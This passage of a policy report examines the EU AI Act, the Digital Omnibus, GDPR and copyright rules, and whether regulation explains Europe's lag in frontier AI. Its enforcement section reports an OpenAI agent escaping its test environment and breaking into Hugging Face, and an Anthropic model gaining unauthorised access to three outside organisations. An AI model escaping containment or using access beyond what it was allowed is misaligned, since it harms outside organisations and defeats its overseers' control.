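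### Extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model does not pose this risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The open-source exemption does not apply to models classified as posing systemic risk.

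Article 55 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds four duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

The Commission meant the threshold to catch the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. That is no longer much. Suppose that each of the 3,800 chips behind Large 4 sustains about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, which is roughly what a recent Nvidia chip manages. The cluster then reaches the threshold in

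$$\frac{10^{25}}{3{,}800 \times 10^{15}} \approx 2.6 \text{ million seconds}$$

or about a month. Any European developer that wants to get near the frontier will therefore have to meet the systemic-risk duties.

### High-risk uses are mostly other companies' problem

The longest and most criticised part of the Act concerns "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring or exam marking, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Whoever puts such a system on the market must manage its risks, check its data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and, before selling it, show that it meets the requirements.

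If a hospital supplier builds a diagnostic tool on Mistral's model, the supplier has most of the EU's duties for high-risk systems. Mistral has to agree with the supplier in writing on what information and technical help it will provide. Mistral would have the full set of duties only if it sold a high-risk system itself.

For a new European developer, the Act works out as follows:

| Rules | What triggers them | Apply from | New developer of a large model? |
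|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model duties | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | August 2025 | Yes |
| Systemic-risk duties | More than 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | August 2025 | Yes, if it aims near the frontier |
| Marking AI-generated content | Offering a system that generates text, images, audio or video | August 2026 | Yes, if it runs its own chatbot |
| High-risk rules | Selling AI for listed uses or products | December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if it sells such a system |

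### A first training run

A start-up in Lyon that plans a first training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will pass the threshold, which may be before training starts. It does not need a licence and can release the model without waiting for approval.

If a training run fails, most of the duties never arise. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission considers the Act to apply to a finished model kept in-house if its use is essential to a product the company sells to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

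The start-up could instead adapt an open-weight model, as Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest Europe should prepare to do. It becomes the legal provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If nobody outside the original developer knows that figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Most fine-tuning uses far less. A company that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, while for an ordinary model it documents only its own changes.

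### The Code of Practice

The Act's wording is general, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a voluntary Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to write down in advance how much risk they will accept, and to test each model for its ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people or escape human control. They also agree to deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

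About two dozen organisations had signed the code of practice by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta was the most prominent company to refuse, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. No leading Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

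Companies that do not sign the Code have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The 2026 amendments to the Act confirm that the Code gives no presumption of conformity, so a signatory that follows it can still break the law. However, the Commission has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for a model developer with worldwide annual turnover $T$ is

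$$F_{\max} = \max(0.03\,T,\ €15\text{ million})$$

according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The fixed amount matters for any company with turnover below €500 million. If Mistral reaches the €1 billion it expects this year, its maximum will be €30 million. For a start-up with €20 million in sales, the limit is €15 million, three-quarters of its turnover. Elsewhere in the Act, smaller firms face whichever amount is lower, but model developers do not get this relief. The Commission must still keep fines proportionate, so the start-up would probably pay much less.

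The duties had applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

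The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the regulators. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, and more than 30 companies received them, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). One set of questions covered safety and the other covered copyright and transparency. The copyright questions went mainly to companies that had skipped the voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a training summary, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

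The hardest case so far involves two incidents. In July, an OpenAI agent that had escaped from its test environment broke into Hugging Face, and over the summer an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who told AI companies on 11 September to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalling models as a last resort. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

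Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. One likely reason is that the Act excludes models still in development, and the OpenAI agent came out of a test. The Commission's reading of that exclusion will also affect European developers, because it determines how much of their internal experimentation the AI Office can examine. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers yet.

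### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law, and split it into two bills. The bill on AI became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

- The rules for listed uses, such as hiring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
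- The rules for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

It also simplified paperwork for small and medium-sized firms and extended many of their concessions to somewhat larger ones. Machinery is now mostly covered by its own safety law instead of the AI Act. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

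The Omnibus barely changed the law for frontier developers. It amended only one provision in the articles on general-purpose models and the related fines, the one on the Code. The Commission can no longer approve the Code through a binding legal act and now only publishes an assessment of whether it is adequate.

Some changes outside those articles do affect developers that also sell products. The AI Office became the only supervisor for most systems that companies build on their own models, which would include a chatbot from Mistral or OpenAI. A European developer therefore deals with one authority instead of up to 27. That authority can inspect its offices and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Developers of existing systems that generate content had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output.

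New bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people took effect on the same day. A developer breaks them if its system foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards, even if it never intended this. Complying may be hardest for companies that publish the weights of image generators, since they cannot filter what other people do with the files. To account for this, the Omnibus makes the standard for safeguards depend partly on how the developer releases the model.

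### Personal data

The second Omnibus bill would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Commission's version states that developers may rely on "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data. The bill was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), so developers still have to follow the existing law.

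The GDPR requires developers to have a legal basis for collecting the personal data on web pages, such as names, opinions and health problems. Asking millions of people for consent is impractical, so developers rely on "legitimate interests" instead. They must show that their aim is lawful, that they need the data to achieve it, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, accepted that AI training can pass this test, but said each case must be assessed separately.

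The purpose limit is a bigger obstacle for data Europe might hope to use as an advantage. If a hospital collected records to treat patients, it normally needs a separate justification to hand them over for training a general-purpose model.

People can ask a company to delete their data. Deleting a web page from a training set is easy, but a trained model doesn't keep the page in any one place, so reliably removing its influence could mean retraining the model. Developers mostly leave the data out of the next training run and filter the current model's answers. Regulators have not settled whether this is enough.

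Data protection rules delayed Meta's plan to train its models on European users' posts by almost a year but left most of it intact. In May 2024 the company told users that it would train on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish regulator, which supervises it in the EU. The European Data Protection Board issued its opinion that December. In April 2025 Meta announced a new plan, limited to adults' public content and users' conversations with its AI, and offered a form for objecting. A court in Cologne refused to stop it, and training began on 27 May.

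A new European developer would not face quite the same obstacle, because it would have no social network to take data from. But the GDPR covers everything a company established in the EU does with personal data, including data about Americans, while it does not cover an American developer that trains in Virginia on Americans' posts. Negele and colleagues count data regulation among the constraints on European AI companies.

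### Copyright

A 2019 EU directive created a copyright exception for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Research organisations doing scientific research may copy anything they can lawfully access, and rightholders cannot forbid it. Companies may copy lawfully accessible works unless the rightholder has opted out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The copyright policy that the AI Act requires of developers must explain how they find and respect these opt-outs.

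The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) points out that the duty to have such a policy applies wherever the model was trained. This is meant to stop foreign developers from gaining an advantage by training under looser laws and then selling in Europe. It does so only partly, because developers owe the duty to the AI Office, so a French publisher seeking damages for copying done in Virginia may still have to sue under American law.

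The exception may also be narrower than developers hoped. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, holding that the exception does not cover song lyrics that a model has memorised and can reproduce. OpenAI could appeal, but if other courts agree, a developer that respected every opt-out could still infringe copyright. Copyright claims can be expensive in the United States too, where Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

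### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of compliance costs are for high-risk systems. A 2021 study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That is a serious expense for a company with ten employees. The study is of little use for estimating costs for frontier models, which the Act did not yet cover in 2021.

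As a rough illustration, if a frontier developer employed 40 people full-time on testing, security, documentation and legal work for the Act, at €250,000 each, it would spend €10 million a year. That is around 1% of the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the most expensive training run of 2026. Leading developers would spend part of this even without the Act, since they already test their models for dangerous abilities and guard their weights.

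Compliance takes up a larger share of training costs for a developer just above the threshold, because many of the tasks are the same regardless of model size. A team of ten would cost €2.5 million, or 6% of a €40 million training run. The Act is therefore probably more of a nuisance for a European start-up training its first large model than for OpenAI or Google.

These sums leave out legal risk, which the data rules make hard to estimate. The European Data Protection Board's opinion allows regulators to order a company to delete a model it trained unlawfully. The developer would lose the entire cost of the training run and whatever the model would have earned.

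## Has regulation made Europe less competitive in AI?

Regulation has probably cost Europe some start-ups and some investment, but there is little evidence that it explains why Europe has no frontier developer. The strongest findings concern the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. The AI Act came too late to have caused the gap with the United States, and its duties for model developers have applied only since August 2025.

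The claim compares today's Europe with an imaginary one that has the same investors, languages and electricity prices but lighter rules. Rules could have held back the real Europe in several ways:

- Investors put in less money because they expect legal trouble or lower profits.
- Founders start fewer companies, or start them elsewhere.
- Foreign developers withhold products, so European firms adopt AI later.
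- Data costs more to collect and use.
- Developers train and test their models outside Europe.

Some people who blame "regulation" mean the AI Act or the GDPR, while others mean general business law, such as the rules on dismissals, bankruptcy and mergers. Postponing the AI Act would not help a company whose main problem is the cost of closing a laboratory.

### Who blames the rules

Mario Draghi made the best-known case that regulation has made Europe less competitive. His 2024 report counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, according to the passages in Collison's *Draghi on Europe*. Lawfare reports that more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized firms name regulatory obstacles and paperwork as their greatest challenge. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), from the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, identifies complex,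 frequently changing rules as the worst problem.

A year after his report, Draghi (2025) said in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* that the AI Act's first rules had caused no major complications and that the Code of Practice had clarified what developers must do. He wanted a pause only for the high-risk rules. His sharpest criticism was of the GDPR, which he said had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American ones.

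In 2023, over 160 chief executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus warned about compliance costs and liability under the AI Act, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop" covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). Mistral also signed the Code of Practice that summer. The Commission refused the delay, although Poland and the Czech Republic also favoured one, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Digital Omnibus later gave the companies much of what they wanted on high-risk systems but left the duties for models in force.

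In May 2026 the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*. They complained of "stifling, unnecessarily complex and often overlapping rules" and wrote that Europe was still debating regulation more than three years after ChatGPT. They did not specifically blame the AI Act or the GDPR, and they also asked for looser merger rules, deeper capital markets and a tougher trade policy. Of the seven companies, only Mistral tries to build leading general-purpose models. The others mostly want to put AI into aircraft, factories, networks and business software, so rules on products and high-risk AI matter more to them than the duties for model developers.

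The Stack quotes two of their peers who disagreed about the cause. David Soldani of Rakuten Mobile thinks Europe lost out on computing platforms, not applications, and Daniel Keiper-Knorr, a venture investor, thinks a single capital market would do more than any subsidy.

Campaign groups reply that American technology companies are behind much of the talk about competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's Omnibus proposals with the industry's lobbying papers and finds close matches, for example on using personal data to train AI. The digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. The two groups argue that looser data rules would mainly help Google, Meta and X, which hold the most personal data, and would therefore make Europe more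 dependent on them.

Matching texts show influence, but they don't show that a proposal is bad. European companies asked for some of the same changes. The argument about who benefits is stronger for data from social networks, which no new European developer has, than for public web pages. A small developer may gain more from a clear rule on web pages than Google would, because Google can afford to litigate an unclear one.

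*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinational companies, looks at who pays for the studies. The Center for Data Innovation estimated that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. The Center belongs to a think tank that takes money from Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, though the think tank calls it insulting to suggest that the money determines its conclusions. The better objection came from researchers at CEPS, the institute behind the cost figures in the estimate, who said the Center had applied the costs of high-risk systems to far too much AI.

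### The GDPR and investment

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the American change from the European one:

$$\delta = (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

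Here $E$ is the average outcome in the EU and $U$ is the average outcome in the United States. Anything that affects both equally, such as a fall in share prices, cancels out. The result measures the law's effect only if $E$ and $U$ would have changed by the same amount without it.

The size of GDPR's effect on EU tech funding depends heavily on the measure used. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports 17.6% fewer deals in the EU and 39.6% less money per deal, relative to the United States. The drop in total funding was smaller. In a typical week, start-ups in one country and one technology category raised $3.38 million less, or about 15% of the $23.18 million average.

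The 2018 paper covered only a few months under the new law. In Competition Policy International, the three economists explain that they later extended the data to 2019 and added start-ups in other countries, including Canada, Israel and Japan. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, again reports fewer deals and less money invested. The effects were much weaker between 2016, when the EU passed the law, and 2018, when companies had to obey it, which strengthens the case that the law caused the declines. The declines were largest for new companies, those that relied on data and those that sold to consumers. AdExchanger's *Academic study shows European startup investments diminished in the wake of GDPR* reports a 36% relative fall in investment.

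Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors also became less willing to lead European deals or to invest alone. A lead investor examines the company and sets the terms, so losing one can stop a funding round even when other investors have money. American investors made around 80 European deals a month in 2014 and about 50 after the GDPR, while their American deals rose from 200 to about 350 a month, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025). But European investors also did fewer deals in American companies. The GDPR posed little risk to most of those companies, so something else was probably also discouraging European investors.

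These studies are good evidence that the GDPR hurt small technology companies for at least a year and a half, but they are poor evidence about frontier models. The data end in 2019, before anyone in Europe was trying to raise a billion euros for a language model, and the companies that suffered most were young consumer businesses.

### The GDPR, apps and data

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store around the time the GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by half. Most apps sell worldwide, so the economists had no clean comparison group of apps outside the law. Changes in Google's store policies could account for some of the exits.

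Apps matter to frontier models indirectly. Google and Meta pay for their AI laboratories with profits from consumer services, which also supply data and hundreds of millions of users. A law that makes consumer services harder to start could therefore leave Europe without a company able to fund a laboratory twenty years later. But Google and Facebook had won their markets long before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Anyone who blames privacy law for Europe's lack of such a company would have to point to the EU's earlier data protection rules, which date from 1995. Goldfarb and Tucker did find in 2011 that European privacy rules had made online banner advertisements much less effective.

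*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud provider. After the GDPR, EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less computation. Storage and computation tend to go together, since data is worth little to a firm that doesn't process it. From the two declines, the paper estimates that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. Draghi's figure almost certainly comes from this estimate.

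*Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, objects to the way Draghi used it. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need, so it raises the cost of data by design. A company that deletes records it had no good reason to keep is doing what the law intended, and a comparison with American firms can't separate the effect of such deletions from the effect of pointless paperwork. The paper also cites research in which privacy rules raise demand, because customers who trust a service use it more.

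The objection is fair about whether the law is worth its cost, but a European firm competing with an American one still has to pay that cost.

For a frontier developer, though, a 20% rise in data costs is small. If it spent $100 million on data alongside a $1.1 billion training run, the rise would add $20 million, or less than 2% of the total. The cloud records also mostly cover ordinary companies and their customer files, whereas a language model learns largely from public web pages. Uncertainty probably matters more than cost, because no estimate of storage prices includes the risk that a regulator orders a model deleted.

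### Studies of the AI Act

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, carried out the broadest test so far, using 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to examine what happened after the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. Patents for core AI techniques grew by 98% in the EU after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, compared with 79% in the United States. They conclude that none of the three packages suppressed innovation.

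This conclusion is much too strong when applied to the AI Act. The only year counted as after the proposal is 2021, when the Act was still a draft with no legal force. Patents are also a poor guide to frontier models, since leading developers keep their training methods secret and European firms naturally file more often at the European Patent Office.

The GDPR comparison in the same paper depends heavily on which patents are counted. Privacy-technology patents grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States. When Tomić and Dragičević counted only "high quality" patents, growth was 71% in the EU and 44% in the United States. But a patent counts as high quality if it has applicants in several countries or inventors in at least three, so a team from France, Belgium and Germany qualifies while a team from California, Texas and New York does not.

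In a statistical comparison of 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, regulation explains about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Industrial structure, public research money and fragmented capital markets each explain between 34% and 51%. The shares add up to over 150% because the causes overlap. However, the comparison measures regulation with an OECD index of product market rules, such as barriers to entry, which captures little of the GDPR or the AI Act. Some of the share attributed to fragmented capital markets may also be due to regulation, since 27 sets of company, tax and insolvency law help to keep those markets apart.

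The paper also rejects the idea of a brain drain, because American inventors work on EU-owned AI patents more often than EU inventors work on American-owned ones. But it classifies inventors by where they live, so a Dutch researcher who moved to San Francisco counts as American. This comparison therefore can't identify Europeans who have left for the US.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, contains an event study of whether shares rose or fell more than usual when the AI Act was proposed in April 2021. Shares in companies that had a large presence in the EU and were quickly hiring for AI did better than others. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for firms used to complying with rules. Investors apparently expected experience of EU regulation to become an advantage.

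A defender of the Act could take this as good news for European industry, but it may equally mean that the Act protects established firms from newcomers, which have no such experience. The second reading fits the fall in the number of new AI start-ups in the EU relative to the United States after April 2021. But the generative AI boom started in San Francisco during the same period and would have caused a relative fall even without a European law. In AI for healthcare, which the high-risk rules cover, device approvals and patent filings show no lasting change after the announcement.

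Surveys suggest larger effects. One-third of European developers at small technology firms had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60% had not, according to Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. Nearly 60% had delayed a launch, according to FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere*. ACT | The App Association commissioned the surveys, which covered more than 1,000 firms. SOMO reports that Apple provides most of the association's funding, but the association denies that sponsors influence its positions.

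The larger problem is that the European answers include firms in Britain, which has no AI Act. Firms may well face a real burden, but the results don't show which law causes it.

### The price of a failed project

Two French writers on innovation, Olivier Coste and Yann Coatanlem, put more weight on employment law than on any digital rule. They argue in *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (2024) that closing a failed project costs a large company several times as much in France or Germany as in the United States, because layoffs take longer and require larger payments. Since most ambitious technology projects fail, the cost of failure determines whether a company tries them.

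The logic is easy to put into a formula. If a project costs $C$, succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leads to dismissals costing $F$, a success must be worth at least

$$W = \frac{C + (1-p)F}{p}$$

for the company to break even on average. Suppose that a project employs 100 people for two years at €100,000 each, so $C$ is €20 million. The table shows how much a success must be worth if the company has to pay dismissed staff for 4 months or for 24 months (invented figures, chosen to show the effect):

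| Chance of success | 4 months' pay | 24 months' pay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €26m | €30m | 16% |
| 20% | €113m | €180m | 59% |

Strict dismissal rules hardly affect safe projects, such as improving a gearbox, but are a heavy burden on risky ones, so companies stay in businesses they know. This explanation fits Europe's strong carmakers and weak software industry better than one based on the GDPR.

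The argument is weaker for an independent frontier developer. If Mistral closed a group of 200 researchers who earned €300,000 each, two years' pay would come to €120 million, roughly an eighth of the projected cost of the largest training run of 2026. Most of a frontier developer's money goes on chips, which employment law doesn't affect. A start-up that fails often has no money left for severance anyway. Employment law probably does more to explain why no large European company used billions from its existing business to build a laboratory like Google's or Meta's and keep it going through years of losses.

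Coste and Coatanlem compare costs across countries, but countries where dismissals are expensive also differ from the United States in many other ways. Denmark and Switzerland make dismissal fairly easy, yet neither has produced a frontier developer. Both are small, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

### Products that arrived late

Several well-known AI products reached Europeans months after Americans, or not at all.

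| Product | First launch or event | In the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Italy blocked it for four weeks in spring 2023 | GDPR |
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU companies | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

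The Digital Markets Act is a competition law for the largest platforms. Apple said it feared that the law's requirement that its features work with rivals' products would weaken privacy and security. This concern may have been sincere, but Apple was also fighting the law and stood to gain from blaming it.

None of these delays came from the AI Act's duties for model developers, which did not yet apply. The FII Institute links the Act to a decision by "the largest open-source provider" to hold back releases in the EU. If that provider is Meta, the link is doubtful, because Meta said in 2024 that its problem was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. Elon Musk has also blamed the GDPR for limits on AI training data at X, according to Tomić and Dragičević.

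Britain received Bard in March 2023 and the Llama models in 2024, although its data protection law is nearly identical to the GDPR. Meta said it saw less regulatory uncertainty there. Italy blocked ChatGPT under the GDPR, which applies in all 27 EU countries, but ChatGPT stayed available in the other 26. How regulators behave seems to matter at least as much as the text of the law, which supports Draghi's complaint that member states add to the GDPR and apply it differently.

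Withholding a product can hurt the companies that would have used it. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* describes a study of Italy's ChatGPT ban by Jeremy Bertomeu and three colleagues. Shares of the Italian firms that stood to gain most from generative AI did about 8.7% worse during the ban. That is a large effect for a four-week interruption to a five-month-old product, and investors may have feared a longer ban or wider hostility to AI. The study measures how investors reacted rather than how much output was lost.

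Delayed releases partly help European model developers. Mistral had less competition at home while Meta's image-reading models and assistant were unavailable there, but European start-ups could not adapt those models. The delays disadvantage users of AI, and they do little to explain the shortage of European models.

### Did the gap come first?

The United States led in large models before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in June 2020. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) reports that the United States has produced 73% of foundation models (large general-purpose models) since 2017. European cloud companies had also been losing market share since at least 2017. Mistral's founders started the company in 2023, knowing that the Act was coming.

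A proposed law can still discourage people before it takes effect. Csernatoni thinks Europe's reputation for strict rules deters founders and investors "before ideas even reach the drawing board", whether or not that reputation is deserved. This could have widened the gap after 2021 but could not have created it.

Timing is kinder to the case against the GDPR than Tomić and Dragičević suggest. They write that the gap in research spending widened steadily from 2005 to 2023, without speeding up when any of the laws arrived. Their own figures for research spending as a share of GDP give a different picture:

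| Period | EU | United States | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–17 | 1.98% | 2.78% | 0.80 |
| 2018–20 | 2.13% | 3.21% | 1.08 |
| 2021–23 | 2.22% | 3.55% | 1.33 |

The gap was 0.82 points in 2005, barely changed over the next decade, and then grew by two-thirds in six years. The growth began about when the GDPR took effect and did not accelerate after the AI Act was proposed. The timing doesn't prove that the GDPR was responsible. European research spending rose throughout, but the gap widened because American spending rose much faster as companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta expanded. A European privacy law is unlikely to have caused that. At most, it helps explain why Europe had fewer companies that could do the same.

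### Countries without an AI Act

The AI Act does not appear to be the main obstacle, because similar countries without an equivalent law are not doing better. Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland have no such law, and none has a domestically owned developer at the frontier. Canada's proposed AI law died in Parliament in January 2025. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no fines. Its copyright law has long been among the most generous to developers, but Japanese models trail too.

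British AI companies raised nearly as much money in 2025 as the EU's, although the EU has more than six times as many people. But a few very large deals inflated the British total, and London was Europe's largest centre for venture capital long before Britain left the EU. Britain also kept the GDPR almost unchanged, so it doesn't show how AI companies would do without that law. Neither does Switzerland, whose own data law is similar.

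Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, which is more than the AI Act requires. Chinese companies still publish the best open-weight models, so heavy regulation can coexist with strong models. But they also have a huge home market that foreign rivals can barely enter, so their success doesn't show that heavy regulation is harmless.

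None of these countries combines a big single market, deep capital markets and cloud giants, as the United States does. That makes them a fair test of whether dropping the AI Act would be enough to make Europe competitive, and it fairly clearly would not be. But the comparison can't show whether the Act makes Europe's bad position slightly worse.

### Is it a false choice?

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford argues that Europe does not have to choose between the two. She attributes Europe's weakness in technology to four other causes: an incomplete single market for digital services, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws combined with a fear of risk, and a failure to attract talented immigrants. If she is right, repealing the EU's digital laws would not be enough to produce a company like Google.

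Csernatoni and Bruegel largely agree. Bruegel calls regulation one potential contributor and probably not the most important. It also faults the Commission for preparing its Omnibus proposals without impact assessments, so nobody had estimated what the deregulation would achieve. The Commission's earlier assessments were also flawed. In a sample of 14 major digital laws proposed since 2019, none of the assessments mentioned a possible harm to growth.

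Bradford's argument works well against people who treat the AI Act as the main cause. But even if other causes are larger, digital rules may still do some harm, as the investment studies suggest. Two of her four causes, the unfinished single market and bankruptcy law, are also matters of regulation, so someone who says that "regulation" has held Europe back could accept most of her list.

Draghi points out that the EU can act fastest on regulation. It can amend the GDPR in a couple of years, whereas building American-sized pension funds would take decades. A small obstacle may therefore be worth removing first, provided politicians don't then treat the job as finished. The European Parliamentary Research Service warned that simplifying digital laws may not be enough to boost innovation.

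Defenders of the Act go further and argue that good rules help companies. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that duties in proportion to risk can turn apparent burdens into competitive advantages. This is plausible. A hospital that can't easily tell a safe diagnostic tool from a dangerous one may buy neither. If the law forces every seller to test its product and document the results, the hospital can buy with more confidence, and careful sellers no longer lose business to careless ones. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, predicts that the Act will reduce dependence on American suppliers in the long run, but only if Europe also reforms its capital markets.

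There is little evidence for this effect, and it would not obviously favour European developers. OpenAI and Google have to meet the same duties when they sell in the EU, so a hospital that trusts AI more might well buy from them. To gain abroad, European developers would need foreign customers who pay extra for compliance with EU law. Mistral's customers reportedly care most about not losing access.

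Trust also depends on stable rules. Funcas warns that postponing parts of the Act weakens the EU's influence over global standards, and EPICENTER, which wants far fewer rules, also objects to constant change. When the EU postponed the August 2026 deadline for the high-risk rules by sixteen months, companies that had already spent money preparing for it were worse off than competitors that had done nothing.

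## What have European public programmes delivered?

Europe's public programmes have delivered a good network of scientific supercomputers, but no gigafactory and no frontier model. The largest programme aims to raise €30 billion for gigafactories, which are very large AI data centres. The EU has firmly committed €1 billion of that and will pay it only once the machines are running. Governments have also announced a frontier research laboratory, paid for several smaller language models and proposed a law on cloud computing.

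### AI factories

An AI factory is a public supercomputer with a support team, shared by researchers, public bodies and companies. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, runs the AI factories programme. Users apply for time on the machines, and small companies get free help. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists 19 AI factories at various stages of construction, plus 13 "antennas", which give countries without a large machine a link to one elsewhere.

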